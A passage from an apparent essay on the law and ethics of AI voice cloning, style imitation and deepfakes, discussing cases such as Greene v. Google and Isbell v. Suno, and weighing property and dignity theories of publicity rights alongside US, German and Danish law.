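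Google argued that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings, which would have made his case a copyright matter for the federal courts. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to a state court in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He reasoned that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM produces, not what Google fed into it, and that a recording can contain a whole performance but never a whole voice. He called the claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI". In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, according to Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). A demurrer is an objection that the plaintiff would have no case even if all his allegations were true, so Greene still has to prove that the voice imitates him.

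In the Tokyo case, TikTok's side argued that the narration used a generic male voice, according to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (2026). But the account was called "Nanami", after one of Kenjiro Tsuda's best-known characters. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, said that a voice, like a portrait, symbolises individual personality. She treated unauthorised use as an infringement if the user obviously intends to exploit the voice's commercial appeal.

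The ruling may be narrower than it sounds. KSL reports that the court dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account had already closed. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), citing the music trade press, adds that the court never decided whether the account had infringed Tsuda's own rights. If so, the ruling established a general rule that voices can have this protection, but did not find that these videos violated it.

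The musician Jason Isbell and several others sued the AI music generator Suno in August 2026. They object that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist, and say their claims don't depend on copyright (Stereogum, *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno*, 2026). Suno answers that the prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, and that nobody can own a style. It also argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, 2026).

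On 24 November the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that added 16 acts, including The Chicks, and the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss the next day. The Tokyo Ticker points out that the denial was procedural, because the motion attacked a complaint that the plaintiffs had since replaced, and Suno can presumably try again. (Elvis Presley's estate has separately sued Suno, according to Henderson (2026), *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.) The amended complaint also covers a newer model that Suno says it trained only on licensed music. If that's true, it may answer a copyright claim, but it doesn't obviously answer this one, since Ford's agency also had a licence for the song it used.

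### When resemblance becomes taking

The courts look at whether the person is distinctive, whether the copier used their name, whether an audience recognises them, whether the copier meant to evoke them, and whether the copier was selling something.

Names, distinctiveness and recognition all help to establish whom a copy identifies, and a lot of one can make up for a lack of another. If you announce an impression of Tom Waits, you are using his identity even if the impression is terrible. Without an announcement, the resemblance alone has to identify him. It then seems fair to ask, as the judge in his case did, whether people who know his voice would mistake yours for it, since a looser test would make singers get his permission just because they sound hoarse too.

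This is easier to prove when the voice is unusual, which is a problem for Greene. Adam Eisgrau of the tech trade group Chamber of Progress told the newspaper that Greene may lose if a jury hears only "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" learned from a large data set. Much of a broadcaster's manner comes from other people. Greene grew up imitating a Pittsburgh baseball announcer, and an older colleague at NPR taught him to talk as if to a friend in the room.

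Intention determines whether the copier is to blame. An instruction to a singer, a prompt, or a name on an account can reveal it, and it's usually easier to prove than how a company trained its model. Greene alleges that Google deliberately made its host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". If he could prove this, it would hardly matter morally whether Google had used his recordings or told an actor to study them.

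Commercial purpose is less important than it appears to be in law. It helps explain why someone wanted a celebrity's identity, and it weakens the excuse that they were making art. But people can also take an identity without a commercial purpose, as the maker of the Labelled Insult does. Meredith Rose, a legal analyst at the consumer group Public Knowledge, told Scientific American that publicity rights suit Johansson but not a 16-year-old girl whose likeness someone has used in sexual imagery. The girl has a stronger complaint than Johansson, but her likeness has no market value to base it on.

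### Innocent resemblance

If OpenAI's account of Sky is right, the actress behind Sky has at least as good a claim to her voice as Johansson has to hers. In a statement her agent gave to *The Washington Post*, the actress said that the backlash sometimes felt personal because Sky was just her natural voice, and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. If stars could forbid any voice that the public confuses with theirs, she would lose work because somebody who sounds like her became famous first.

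The actress's claim protects her, but it doesn't automatically protect the company that hires her. An agency that wants Midler can audition fifty singers and pick the one who sounds most like her. That singer has done nothing wrong, and nobody has to tell her to imitate anyone, but the agency has still set out to use Midler's identity. To judge whether the resemblance is innocent, it is useful to ask whether the agency would have wanted this singer if Midler had never been famous.

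If the company chose the voice innocently and then discovers that listeners mistake it for Johansson's, it can't just carry on, but dropping the actress punishes her for other people's mistake. Crediting her, or saying plainly that the voice isn't Johansson's, would respect both women, at least if listeners notice. The company shouldn't then hint at Johansson in its publicity.

A synthetic voice that belongs to nobody is an easier case. Rose points out that any randomly generated voice is bound to sound like at least one real person, who might then demand compensation. Paying everyone who sounds like it would be absurd. But the company can alter the voice without putting an actress out of work, so a well-founded complaint of confusion is usually enough reason to do so.

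### Why style is free

Copyright protects the expression in a particular work, such as its sentences or its melody, and leaves ideas and styles for anyone to use. Writers learn by imitating other writers, and genres exist because many people imitate the same ones. If Dashiell Hammett had owned the hard-boiled style, Raymond Chandler would have needed his permission to write in it. A right in style would also be very hard to define, because a judge would have to decide how much of a common technique, such as Ernest Hemingway's use of short sentences, belongs to one writer. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, use "signature style" for an artist's distinctive and recognisable way of expressing themselves, but concede that style is difficult to define and quantify.

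Artists who object to style imitation have several complaints. Many object that developers trained on their work without permission. This complaint is about copying the works, and would apply even if no user ever asked for an imitation. Others object to the use of their names. Users of early image generators typed the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski so often that he worried people searching for his work would find the imitations instead. Misdirecting searches for his name does affect his identity, and he could object to it even if the pictures looked nothing like his.

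The remaining objection is to imitating the manner itself. Hutiri and colleagues point out that an artist may take years to develop a signature style, and that many artists don't want theirs in AI outputs at all. Effort doesn't generally give people a right to exclude imitators, even when their objection is easy to sympathise with. If a chef spends ten years developing a way of cooking, the restaurant next door is generally free to copy it, even if learning it takes only a month.

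Leaving style free for anyone to copy may have been tolerable only because copying was slow. A human imitator takes months to write a novel and usually brings some taste of their own to it, so the original author rarely faces more than a few rivals at once. The users who flooded social media in early 2025 with AI-generated pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli did what a fan with a pencil had always been free to do, but in seconds and without learning to draw.

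In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed on the closely related question of whether competition from a language model's output should count against training it on books. William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the effort. He thought flooding a market in this way could count heavily against a developer's fair use defence, but the authors in his case had offered too little evidence of it.

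Chhabria is right that scale changes the amount of harm, but it doesn't follow that each imitation wrongs the author, any more than a hundred rival bakeries would wrong the first baker. Scale is a better argument for changing market rules, such as making developers pay into a fund for authors, because rules that worked when imitation was slow may stop supporting writers. A developer who sells a million imitations is also more responsible for their combined effect than a user who asks for one story.

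### The Novelist's Manner

The story doesn't take the novelist's identity, because her name isn't on it and nobody would attribute it to her. That holds even if she complains both that the user intended to imitate her and that some readers would recognise her manner. The story reminds readers of her, as Frito-Lay would have been free to remind listeners of Waits. The user typed her name only to describe the kind of story they wanted, as someone might when asking a bookseller for one.

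She may still dislike the story, and if thousands of users do what this one did, she may sell fewer books. But she shares that harm with every writer who has had imitators, and the user hasn't wronged her.

Small changes to the case would give her a real complaint. If the user posts the story as one of her lost works, readers will judge her by it. If a company advertises a feature that writes like her, it is using her name to sell its product even though no reader is confused, which is roughly what Isbell and the other plaintiffs accuse Suno of doing. And if the system introduces itself as the author and discusses the story in the first person, it is reproducing her persona as well as her manner. None of these complaints depends on how closely the prose resembles hers.

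### When taking a person is justified

The Minister's Speech uses the minister's identity, since the joke works only if people know who the minister is. If this is acceptable, it must be because satire justifies it.

Satirists can't be expected to ask permission, because politicians would refuse it for jokes they disliked. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously protected a crude parody advert in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact. The Court held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress caused by a publication like this without showing that it contains a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court worried that a rule against outrageous satire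 would let juries punish speakers whose views they disliked.

Critics, biographers and novelists have a similar defence. If biographers needed consent, they could write only authorised lives. In 2018 a California court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim against the makers of a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, reasoning that nobody owns history, whether or not they are famous. The defence covers invented dialogue that is broadly faithful, but not damaging falsehoods that audiences will take as fact. Novelists can invent more because readers don't expect fiction to be accurate, but if a novelist invents a crime for a recognisable neighbour, people may still believe it even though the book is labelled a novel.

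California's courts use the transformative-use test to decide when free expression defeats a publicity claim. *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001) distinguishes works that use a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something new from works in which the likeness is the "very sum and substance". Saderup lost because he sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges. In 2003 DC Comics won against the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, whom it had depicted as half-worm villains called the Autumn brothers. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit applied the test to a video game whose quarterback matched the college player Sam Keller in height, weight, shirt number and home state, and ruled against the game's makers because the character did exactly what Keller was known for.

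A comic speech does well on this test, while a digital duplicate built to answer as the person would does badly, however much engineering went into it. But the test measures how much the copier has added, which is a poor guide to how badly the copier has treated someone. The Labelled Insult might pass easily, because the clip shows its victim saying things she never said in a situation she was never in. A sober drama about real events adds much less, yet is far easier to defend. The test makes more sense as a way to stop businesses from selling a celebrity's likeness without paying than as a general account of when imitation is justified.

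A better justification for the Minister's Speech is that the minister has power over the audience, and the audience is entitled to mock how the minister uses it. If the minister dodges questions with the same three phrases, no one can make fun of this without repeating the phrases. This entitlement might outweigh a real claim of the minister's, or the minister might have no claim at all. A hiker who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard is justified, but the owner still has a claim, so the hiker should probably apologise and pay for the lock. The satirist owes the minister no apology or compensation, which suggests that people who take public office have no claim against open mockery of how they do the job.

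Satire stops justifying an imitation when the audience can't tell that it's a joke. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so. Without a label, a written speech full of obvious exaggeration is easier to recognise as parody than a realistic recording is. If the user asked for the minister's actual voice announcing a plausible tax rise, nothing would mark it as a joke once someone cut off the first few seconds.

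The purpose of a joke also matters. Samsung told the court that its robot was a parody, and the court replied that the joke served to sell video recorders. A crisp company that used the minister's speech in an advert would have the same difficulty. So would someone who made the minister describe a sexual humiliation unrelated to the job, although American law might well protect them. If the user replaced the minister with a neighbour who has a stammer, the speech could be just as funny to people who know him, but he holds no office and has no power over them that they need to be free to mock.

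## Identity as property

Bette Midler and Tom Waits both won money from advertisers who had hired other people to sing. The simplest explanation is that the advertisers took something that belonged to the two singers. The property account applies this explanation to copying people in general:

1. A person's identity (their voice, manner or persona) has value that others can exploit.
2. That value belongs to the person, because they made it or for some other reason.
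3. Anyone who uses what belongs to someone else without permission, or without paying, violates that person's ownership.
4. So anyone who exploits a person's identity without permission or payment wrongs that person.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise for celebrities, and most of the argument is about the second. The third is ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish permission from payment. Owners can usually refuse to sell, so nobody may take your car against your will and leave you a fair price. A weaker right would entitle you only to the price. Waits refused on principle to do commercials, so a right to a fee would have given him much less than he wanted.

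### How publicity became property

American courts began to treat identity as property with *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Leading baseball players had given Haelan the exclusive right to sell gum with their photographs. Topps knew this and signed players too. It argued that New York law gave the players only a right of privacy, which they couldn't transfer, so Haelan had no right that Topps could violate.

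The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from any right to privacy, a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He observed that many famous people are happy to appear in adverts but would object to not being paid. Moldawer (2025), in *From Now to Eternity*, identifies this transferability as the crucial new element. The court had a practical reason to make the right transferable. The players had signed with both companies, so the only party with a grievance was a gum company, which couldn't claim hurt feelings and needed a right it could buy.

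Melville Nimmer, then a lawyer at Paramount Pictures, supplied a theory the following year in his article *The Right of Publicity*. *AI Influencers and a Right of Publicity* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes his premise that "every person is entitled to the fruit of his labors". Nimmer also wanted the right to cover the owners of animals and businesses. This follows from his premise, since making a dog famous can also take years of work. But labor is a strangely impersonal basis for a right in one's own identity.

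In 1977, the US Supreme Court allowed Hugo Zacchini's claim over the broadcast of his human cannonball act. It reasoned that showing the whole act threatened his income from it, that protection would encourage performers to develop such acts, and that the television station shouldn't get for nothing what it would normally have to buy. The case is a weak precedent for owning an identity, though. Moldawer quotes a participant in a Yale workshop who observed that Zacchini's claim would have been the same if he had fired a pig out of the cannon.

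### Do people earn their identities?

Nimmer's axiom goes back to John Locke. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that belonged to everyone in common. He answered that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. A person who gathers acorns mixes his labour with them and so makes them his, at least if he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Similarly, a singer takes notes and techniques available to everyone and works them into a voice that people will pay to hear.

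The legal scholar Michael Madow argued against this view in *Private Ownership of Public Image* (1993). Fame depends partly on luck and partly on publicists, journalists and above all audiences, who help decide what a star means. Judy Garland, for example, didn't set out to become an icon for gay men, and her gay fans helped make her one. If labour creates ownership, those fans should own a share of her image. Earlier performers should also own a share of the personas they helped shape, such as the baseball announcer whom the radio host David Greene grew up imitating.

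A defender can reply that an owner needn't have done all the work. A farmer owns his wheat even though he was lucky with the rain and his customers' tastes determine its price. And whatever share the audience deserves, an advertiser surely deserves less. This is a good reply if somebody has to own the persona. But wheat needs an owner because two people can't eat the same loaf, whereas any number of people can imitate Garland at once. Perhaps nobody should own her persona, just as nobody owns a language that millions of people helped shape. Robert Nozick, who was broadly sympathetic to Locke, asked whether someone who pours his can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses his juice. A star who puts years of work into popular culture may have done something similar.

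The labour theory also gives most people a weak claim to their own identity, because they got their names from their parents and their faces from their genes. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer with millions of followers, had designers who worked on every detail of her. Schwartz concludes that the theory gives a stronger reason to protect characters like her than to protect ordinary human beings. Counting the work people put into their appearance would still leave someone who neglects theirs with a weak claim to their own face.

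The theory has a similar problem with the Novelist's Manner. The novelist worked on her prose for decades but did no work to produce her natural voice, so if labour creates ownership, she owns her style more clearly than her voice. The user who asked for a story like hers would then be stealing from her, and most young writers would be stealing from the authors they imitate. A Lockean can avoid this by saying that ownership of styles wouldn't leave enough and as good for others. That seems right, but then what the novelist owns depends on other writers' needs rather than on her labour.

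### Owning yourself

Locke's premise that people own themselves may justify property in identity better without his argument about labour. The premise covers everyone from birth, including people who have never been famous or worked on their image.

Owning your body does not obviously give you ownership of your likeness. If you own your throat, nobody may interfere with it, but a voice clone doesn't touch it. Similarly, owning a house doesn't normally entitle you to stop people from painting pictures of it. Defenders of the property view need a reason to think that self-ownership covers the sound of a voice as well as the throat. Sturino (2023) notes in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* that philosophers who write about ownership of the body have mostly not discussed this.

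The obvious reason is that the sound identifies the person. But identical twins show that owning a feature is different from being identified by it. Suppose one twin lets a studio make a deepfake of her and the other refuses. Sturino accepts that the studio hasn't violated the second twin's rights, even if she hates the film. That's plausible as long as the film presents its subject as the first twin. If the studio advertises it under the second twin's name, she has a strong complaint, even though the studio had permission to use a face exactly like hers. Her complaint is about attribution, and it's hard to see what owning the face adds to it.

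### Free rides and circles

Unjust enrichment avoids the question of who deserves fame. In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), a dispute over parody baseball cards, a federal appeals court summarised the idea. Whether a celebrity's commercial value comes from hard work, the media or "pure dumb luck", letting other people help themselves to it serves no social purpose. (The court still ruled for the parodist, on free speech grounds.)

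But people often benefit from one another's efforts without paying. A café next to a theatre owes the actors nothing for the customers they bring. Enrichment is unjust only if it comes from something that belonged to someone else, so the argument assumes the ownership it is meant to prove. The legal scholars Stacey Dogan and Mark Lemley have made this objection. According to Schwartz, Wee Jin Yeo replies that such worries concern how far the right should reach, not whether it should exist. This reply has some force, because the café is merely near the actors, while an advertiser who clones a singer's voice makes her part of its product and saves a fee.

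But the advertiser would have had to pay that fee only if she could have stopped it from using her voice. The legal philosopher Felix Cohen made the general point in 1935 that courts protect a trade name because it is valuable, even though much of its value comes from the protection. Frank came close to admitting this in *Haelan* when he said it didn't matter whether the players' right was called property, since the label meant only that "courts enforce a claim which has pecuniary worth".

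The argument is only partly circular. Companies would pay celebrities for real endorsements even if the law let anyone use their pictures, because a star's actual recommendation is worth more than a photograph. The law creates only the value of exclusivity. Some of the price of a house also depends on trespass law, and nobody concludes that houses can't belong to people. So the objection defeats only the argument that a person owns her identity because it is worth money, and doesn't affect arguments for ownership on other grounds.

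### Incentives and overuse

Economic arguments avoid this circularity because they openly recommend that the law create a right for the sake of its results. Chief Justice Rose Bird of California made one such argument in a 1979 dissent, reasoning that protecting the economic value of people's identities gives them a powerful incentive to develop the talents that make them famous.

This incentive probably doesn't matter much to stars. They earn most of their money from singing or acting, and few would have chosen another career because someone might use their face on merchandise. Digital replicas strengthen the argument, most of all for little-known performers, because they can replace the performance itself. Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, ask why a studio would keep hiring an extra if it could own the extra's likeness permanently.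 A session singer or narrator faces the same threat, and might never train if clones took all the work.

The argument that property rights in a voice encourage singers to perform depends on society wanting more performances. If cloned voices could supply all the singing anyone wanted, there would be no need to encourage singers, but a singer whose voice somebody had cloned would still think she had a complaint.

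The other economic argument is that a single owner has a reason to limit how much an identity is used. A pasture open to everyone gets overgrazed, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. Richard Posner suggested in 1978 that a photograph could likewise lose its advertising value, perhaps entirely, if many companies used it for different products. He and William Landes later argued that preventing such overuse is the best economic reason for publicity rights, rather than encouraging people to become celebrities.

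Schwartz reports two objections. The legal scholar Mark McKenna points out that one person's use of an identity doesn't use it up, and that most crazes end because something more interesting comes along. Madow cites cases in which very heavy advertising made an image more valuable. Both points are reasons against a general right over identity, but overuse is a real danger with endorsements. A singer's recommendation of one brand of crisps may influence shoppers, but it won't if the singer seems to recommend nine hundred products, and voice cloning makes it easy to create that impression.

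But the argument requires only that the singer's identity have a single owner, and that owner doesn't have to be her. A talent agency might manage her image more profitably than she does. If efficient use were all that mattered, there would be a case for giving her identity to the agency in the first place, which almost everyone would regard as taking it from her.

### Sturino's single question

Sturino defends property as a better basis for restricting deepfakes than privacy or defamation. A deepfake made from public pictures needn't reveal anything private. Whether it defames someone can depend on how it is labelled and whose opinion counts. A fake video of a man eating beef, for example, might scandalise only his religious community. The property argument depends only on whether the maker used a person's likeness without consent. If they did, there are grounds to disallow the video, even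 if it shows the person drinking a glass of water and the maker didn't want money.

In support, Sturino points out that companies already own fictional characters. Disney paid $4 billion for Marvel in 2009, largely to get characters like Spider-Man. The argument is that if Disney can own Spider-Man, a real person should be able to own her likeness, especially since she, unlike Spider-Man, can suffer from its misuse. But Disney's rights come from the people who invented Spider-Man, whereas nobody invented the real person. Her capacity to suffer is a good reason to protect her from harm, but it would be just as good a reason if nobody could own a likeness.

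The single question also has a drawback. When someone takes your likeness, your complaint may be mostly about what he makes it do, whereas your complaint about a stolen car is much the same wherever the thief drives it. The property argument can condemn the Labelled Insult, but only for the same reason it would condemn a clip of the same woman drinking water.

News reports also use people's likenesses without consent, so Sturino adds an exception for uses vital to the public interest, such as circulating a picture of a violent fugitive. A deepfake version of the Minister's Speech wouldn't qualify, because a comic sketch isn't vital to the public interest. Yet Sturino objects to the privacy argument partly because it could silence satirists and comedians. To avoid silencing them too, Sturino would need a much wider exception, and one question would then no longer be enough to judge a use.

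### Tennessee and Khaby Lame

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 2024, turns something like this theory into law by giving every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The Act covers a simulated voice if people can readily identify the individual, so a company can't avoid liability by saying that it never used the real voice. Liability extends beyond advertisers to people who knowingly publish an unauthorised copy of someone's voice, and to those who distribute software whose primary purpose is to make such copies. Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity* describes the Act as a direct response to developments the music industry anticipated.

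Because the Act gives the right to every individual, it partly answers the objection that property leaves out people whose identities have no market value. People can own things that nobody would buy. But someone who sues over stolen property usually wants it back or wants its market price, and the market price of an unknown person's voice may be a few dollars. The daughter in the Emergency Call has a serious complaint against the fraudster who used her voice to frighten her parent, but her complaint is not about an unpaid licence fee.

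For a few celebrities, the sums could be enormous. Khaby Lame became the most popular creator on TikTok with silent videos showing easy ways to do things that other people have made complicated. In January 2026 he agreed to sell the company that manages his brand to Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong firm, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $975 million. According to the European Union's IP Helpdesk (2026), the terms allowed the buyer to make digital twins from his face, voice and behavioural patterns, and gave it exclusive rights to his brand for 36 months.

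Rich Sparkle Holdings announced in *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame's Core Company* (2026) that it had completed the purchase and that annual sales could reach $4 billion. However, TheWrap reported in *TikTok's Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* (2026) that the company's regulatory filing of 31 March still made completion conditional on an investigation of the business and the stock exchange's approval. No filing showed that Lame had received his 75 million shares. The share price had fallen from $150 to $8.52, and one investor told TheWrap he thought the whole thing was a scam.

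The $975 million was therefore never a reliable measure of what Lame's identity is worth. At $8.52 a share, Rich Sparkle was worth $124 million, which implies about 15 million existing shares, and it had promised him roughly five times that many new ones. The terms are still informative because they cover his manner as well as his face. Lame ends many videos with a shrug and both palms held out, which Rich Sparkle's announcement called an "unmistakable gesture". He can charge for performing it, but if he owned the gesture itself, he could also charge other comedians for shrugging at a camera. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and the property account needs a further principle to keep his rights against everyone else from expanding to cover whatever he has put up for sale.

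### The Advert and the Private Companion

The Advert, in which a singer's cloned voice sells crisps, is the best case for the property account. The snack company chose her voice because it sells, and used it without paying her a fee. She may lose more than that fee, since a rival crisp maker will pay less for an exclusive endorsement once her voice is advertising someone else's product. The account also explains why labelling the voice as AI-made would not be enough, since the company would still be benefiting commercially from her identity without paying her.

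Some of the grounds support her more than others. Labour gives her a claim, but it also gives her producers and songwriters one. Incentives add little, because she would have become a singer anyway. The arguments from the saved fee and the danger of overuse are more convincing, provided she has some prior claim to decide who uses her voice.

Suppose the company sends her a cheque the day after the advert airs, for what she would have charged plus something extra for the lost crisp deal. If she had lost only money, she would have no complaint left. But she could still reasonably be furious, particularly if, like Waits, she doesn't do commercials. A property theorist will say that owners have a veto, as you do over your car, but most of the grounds for property don't explain why she should have one. The cheque has reversed the unjust enrichment and restored any incentive, and the argument from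 overuse would give her a veto only to keep her price up. Self-ownership would give her one for its own sake, but only if it extends from her throat to the sound of her voice.

The Private Companion is an even harder case for the property account. Ruth's acquaintance sells nothing, and the chatbot doesn't reduce what anyone would pay for her company, which was never for sale. The user already had the messages because Ruth sent them. Sturino leaves open whether the property argument forbids deepfakes that people make purely for themselves, and mentions a Quebec case that allowed a photographer to take a stranger's picture in public but not to publish it without her consent. A strict property theorist could insist that the user has trespassed on something of Ruth's, even if only in private. But if Ruth found out about the chatbot and the user offered to pay for it, she would probably think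 the user had misunderstood why she was upset.

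## Imitation as an injury to dignity

The user's offer to pay for the chatbot would put a price on Ruth. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that you can replace anything that has a price with something of equal value, but a person has no equivalent and so has dignity rather than a price. So on the dignity account, no fee makes up for the wrong of copying someone.

Writers on the subject use "dignity" in two senses. One is the equal standing of persons. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron compares a society that respects it to an aristocracy with a single high rank to which everyone belongs. Kant's version is that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Passengers use a bus driver to get home, but they don't wrong her unless they treat her only as a means of getting there. The other sense is protection from humiliation, which is being lowered in other people's eyes or your own. A hospital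 that carelessly leaves a patient half-dressed in a corridor humiliates him without using him for anything.

### From the camera to four torts

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, published *The Right to Privacy* in 1890, two years after the first Kodak camera went on sale. Courts had long stopped people from publishing others' private letters, usually saying they were protecting property. Warren and Brandeis imagined a man who writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. The law would stop a stranger from publishing this fact, although nobody would pay to read it. They concluded that the courts were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same principle should protect people from photographers and newspapers.

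New York's highest court rejected a claim for injured dignity in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). A flour company had put a portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on 25,000 adverts without asking her. She said that people who recognised her had jeered, and that the shock had confined her to bed. The majority remarked that other people would have taken the picture as a compliment, and left any remedy to the legislature. After a public outcry, New York passed a statute in 1903 against using people's names or pictures for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute covered what had happened to Roberson, but not the same humiliation from a non-commercial use.

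In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), Georgia's Supreme Court took the opposite view. An insurer had printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, a healthy-looking artist, beside one of a shabby and sickly man. The caption had Pavesich say he had bought the company's insurance, which he hadn't. The court held that someone in his position realises "that his liberty has been taken away from him", and compared him to a slave. The comparison is grotesque, especially from judges in Georgia, but it shows that they objected to the insurer using him at all, even in an advert that made him look sensible.

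By 1960 American courts had decided hundreds of privacy cases. William Prosser, the leading authority on torts, sorted them into four kinds of wrong: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising private facts, putting someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness. He thought these had very little in common, and that the law against appropriation protected something close to property. Edward Bloustein replied in *Privacy as an Aspect of Human Dignity* (1964) that the law protected a single interest, dignity, in all four. In his view, an advertiser who uses a man's face degrades him by making him part of commerce against his will, just as a peeping neighbour degrades him by watching.

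Bloustein explains the early cases better, since hardly anyone would have paid for Roberson's face or Pavesich's. He can also explain why the victim of the Labelled Insult has a complaint. The clip reveals no private fact and involves no intrusion, viewers don't believe it, and its maker may gain nothing from it, so she could fail under all four of Prosser's torts. But a judge can't do much with an instruction simply to protect dignity, whereas under Prosser's categories, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1977, plaintiffs at least know what they have to prove. The two views are compatible if the torts are the rules by which the law protects dignity. The legal scholars Benjamin Zipursky and John Goldberg hold something like this, since they think all four torts protect dignity.

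### Germany and Denmark

Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 1954 the country's highest civil court relied on this, and on the constitutional right to develop one's personality freely, to recognise a general personality right. The case concerned a newspaper that had printed a lawyer's formal demand for a correction as if it were an ordinary reader's letter. Courts later applied the right to protect Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine published an invented interview with her. In 1973 the Constitutional Court upheld her award of 15,000 marks.

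A later case came closer to deepfakes. A business magazine mocked Ron Sommer, the head of Deutsche Telekom, with a photomontage of him sitting on a crumbling letter T. Readers could tell that the scene was a joke, but not that someone had also stretched his head slightly, making him less attractive. In 2005 the Constitutional Court held that the satirical setting didn't automatically excuse the stretching, because people assume that a photograph of a face shows how the person looks.

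German judges weigh the personality right against free expression in each case, so they can consider how a particular copy affects the person imitated. But this means people can't always predict what they are allowed to publish.

Denmark is attempting a more definite rule. On 8 October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance and voice without their consent, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill would also protect artists against imitations of their performances. It still needed parliament's approval, The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that day. An earlier draft was due to take effect on 1 July, and Stampe now hopes the law will take effect in the new year.

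That draft protected people until 50 years after their death and relied on the European Union's Digital Services Act to get unauthorised imitations taken down, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). It exempted imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. The European Commission IP Helpdesk (2026) says the exemption would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The bill introduced in October keeps a similar exemption, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

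The Danish approach changes copyright law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that Europeans have traditionally protected voice and image as personality rights, and that treating them as intellectual property could make them transferable. Like Sturino's property argument, the rule depends mainly on whether the person consented. This means victims don't have to persuade a judge that they were humiliated, but also that the rule isn't really about dignity.

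### Goodyear's proposal

In *Dignity and Deepfakes* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Goodyear calls for American law to return to the concerns of Warren and Brandeis. He argues that deepfakes cause three connected harms: people lose control of how they appear to others, their reputations suffer, and they may feel so ashamed that they withdraw from society. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday life to a stage on which people maintain a "face" that others can refuse to recognise. In one of Goodyear's examples, an American school's athletic director faked a recording of the principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs, and the principal was briefly suspended.

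Goodyear would use the right of publicity against such fakes. Some states allow a claim only if the copier had a commercial purpose. He wants those states to follow California's common law, under which any advantage to the copier is enough, and he thinks revenge and sexual gratification count as advantages.

The other change concerns platforms, which Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects from most claims over what their users post, except those involving intellectual property. If the right of publicity counts as intellectual property, a platform that ignores a complaint about a deepfake risks liability, so it has a reason to take the deepfake down. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity claims fall within the exception. Judges would still have to protect free speech, and Goodyear suggests that they weigh the degree of harm and the maker's intent as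 well as any commercial purpose.

He prefers this to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. He thinks the Act is too narrow because a fake can degrade someone without being sexual. He also thinks it is probably unconstitutional because its removal procedure has no exception for parody or matters of public concern.

Classifying a person's face as intellectual property is an odd way to protect dignity. Goodyear blames that classification for making courts forget about dignity. Of the 227 decisions he found that discussed the right of publicity close to the words "intellectual property", only 11 used the word "dignity". He still defends the classification, arguing that it gets around section 230 without new legislation and that intellectual property law can serve dignity as well as commerce. He may be right, but judges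 who have spent decades treating publicity as a commercial right may continue to do so even when a victim needs them to protect dignity.

*Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (Bosher, 2026) proposes a new right for the United Kingdom. Everyone would have the right automatically and nobody could waive it, which fits the idea that dignity isn't for sale.

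### Virtual domination

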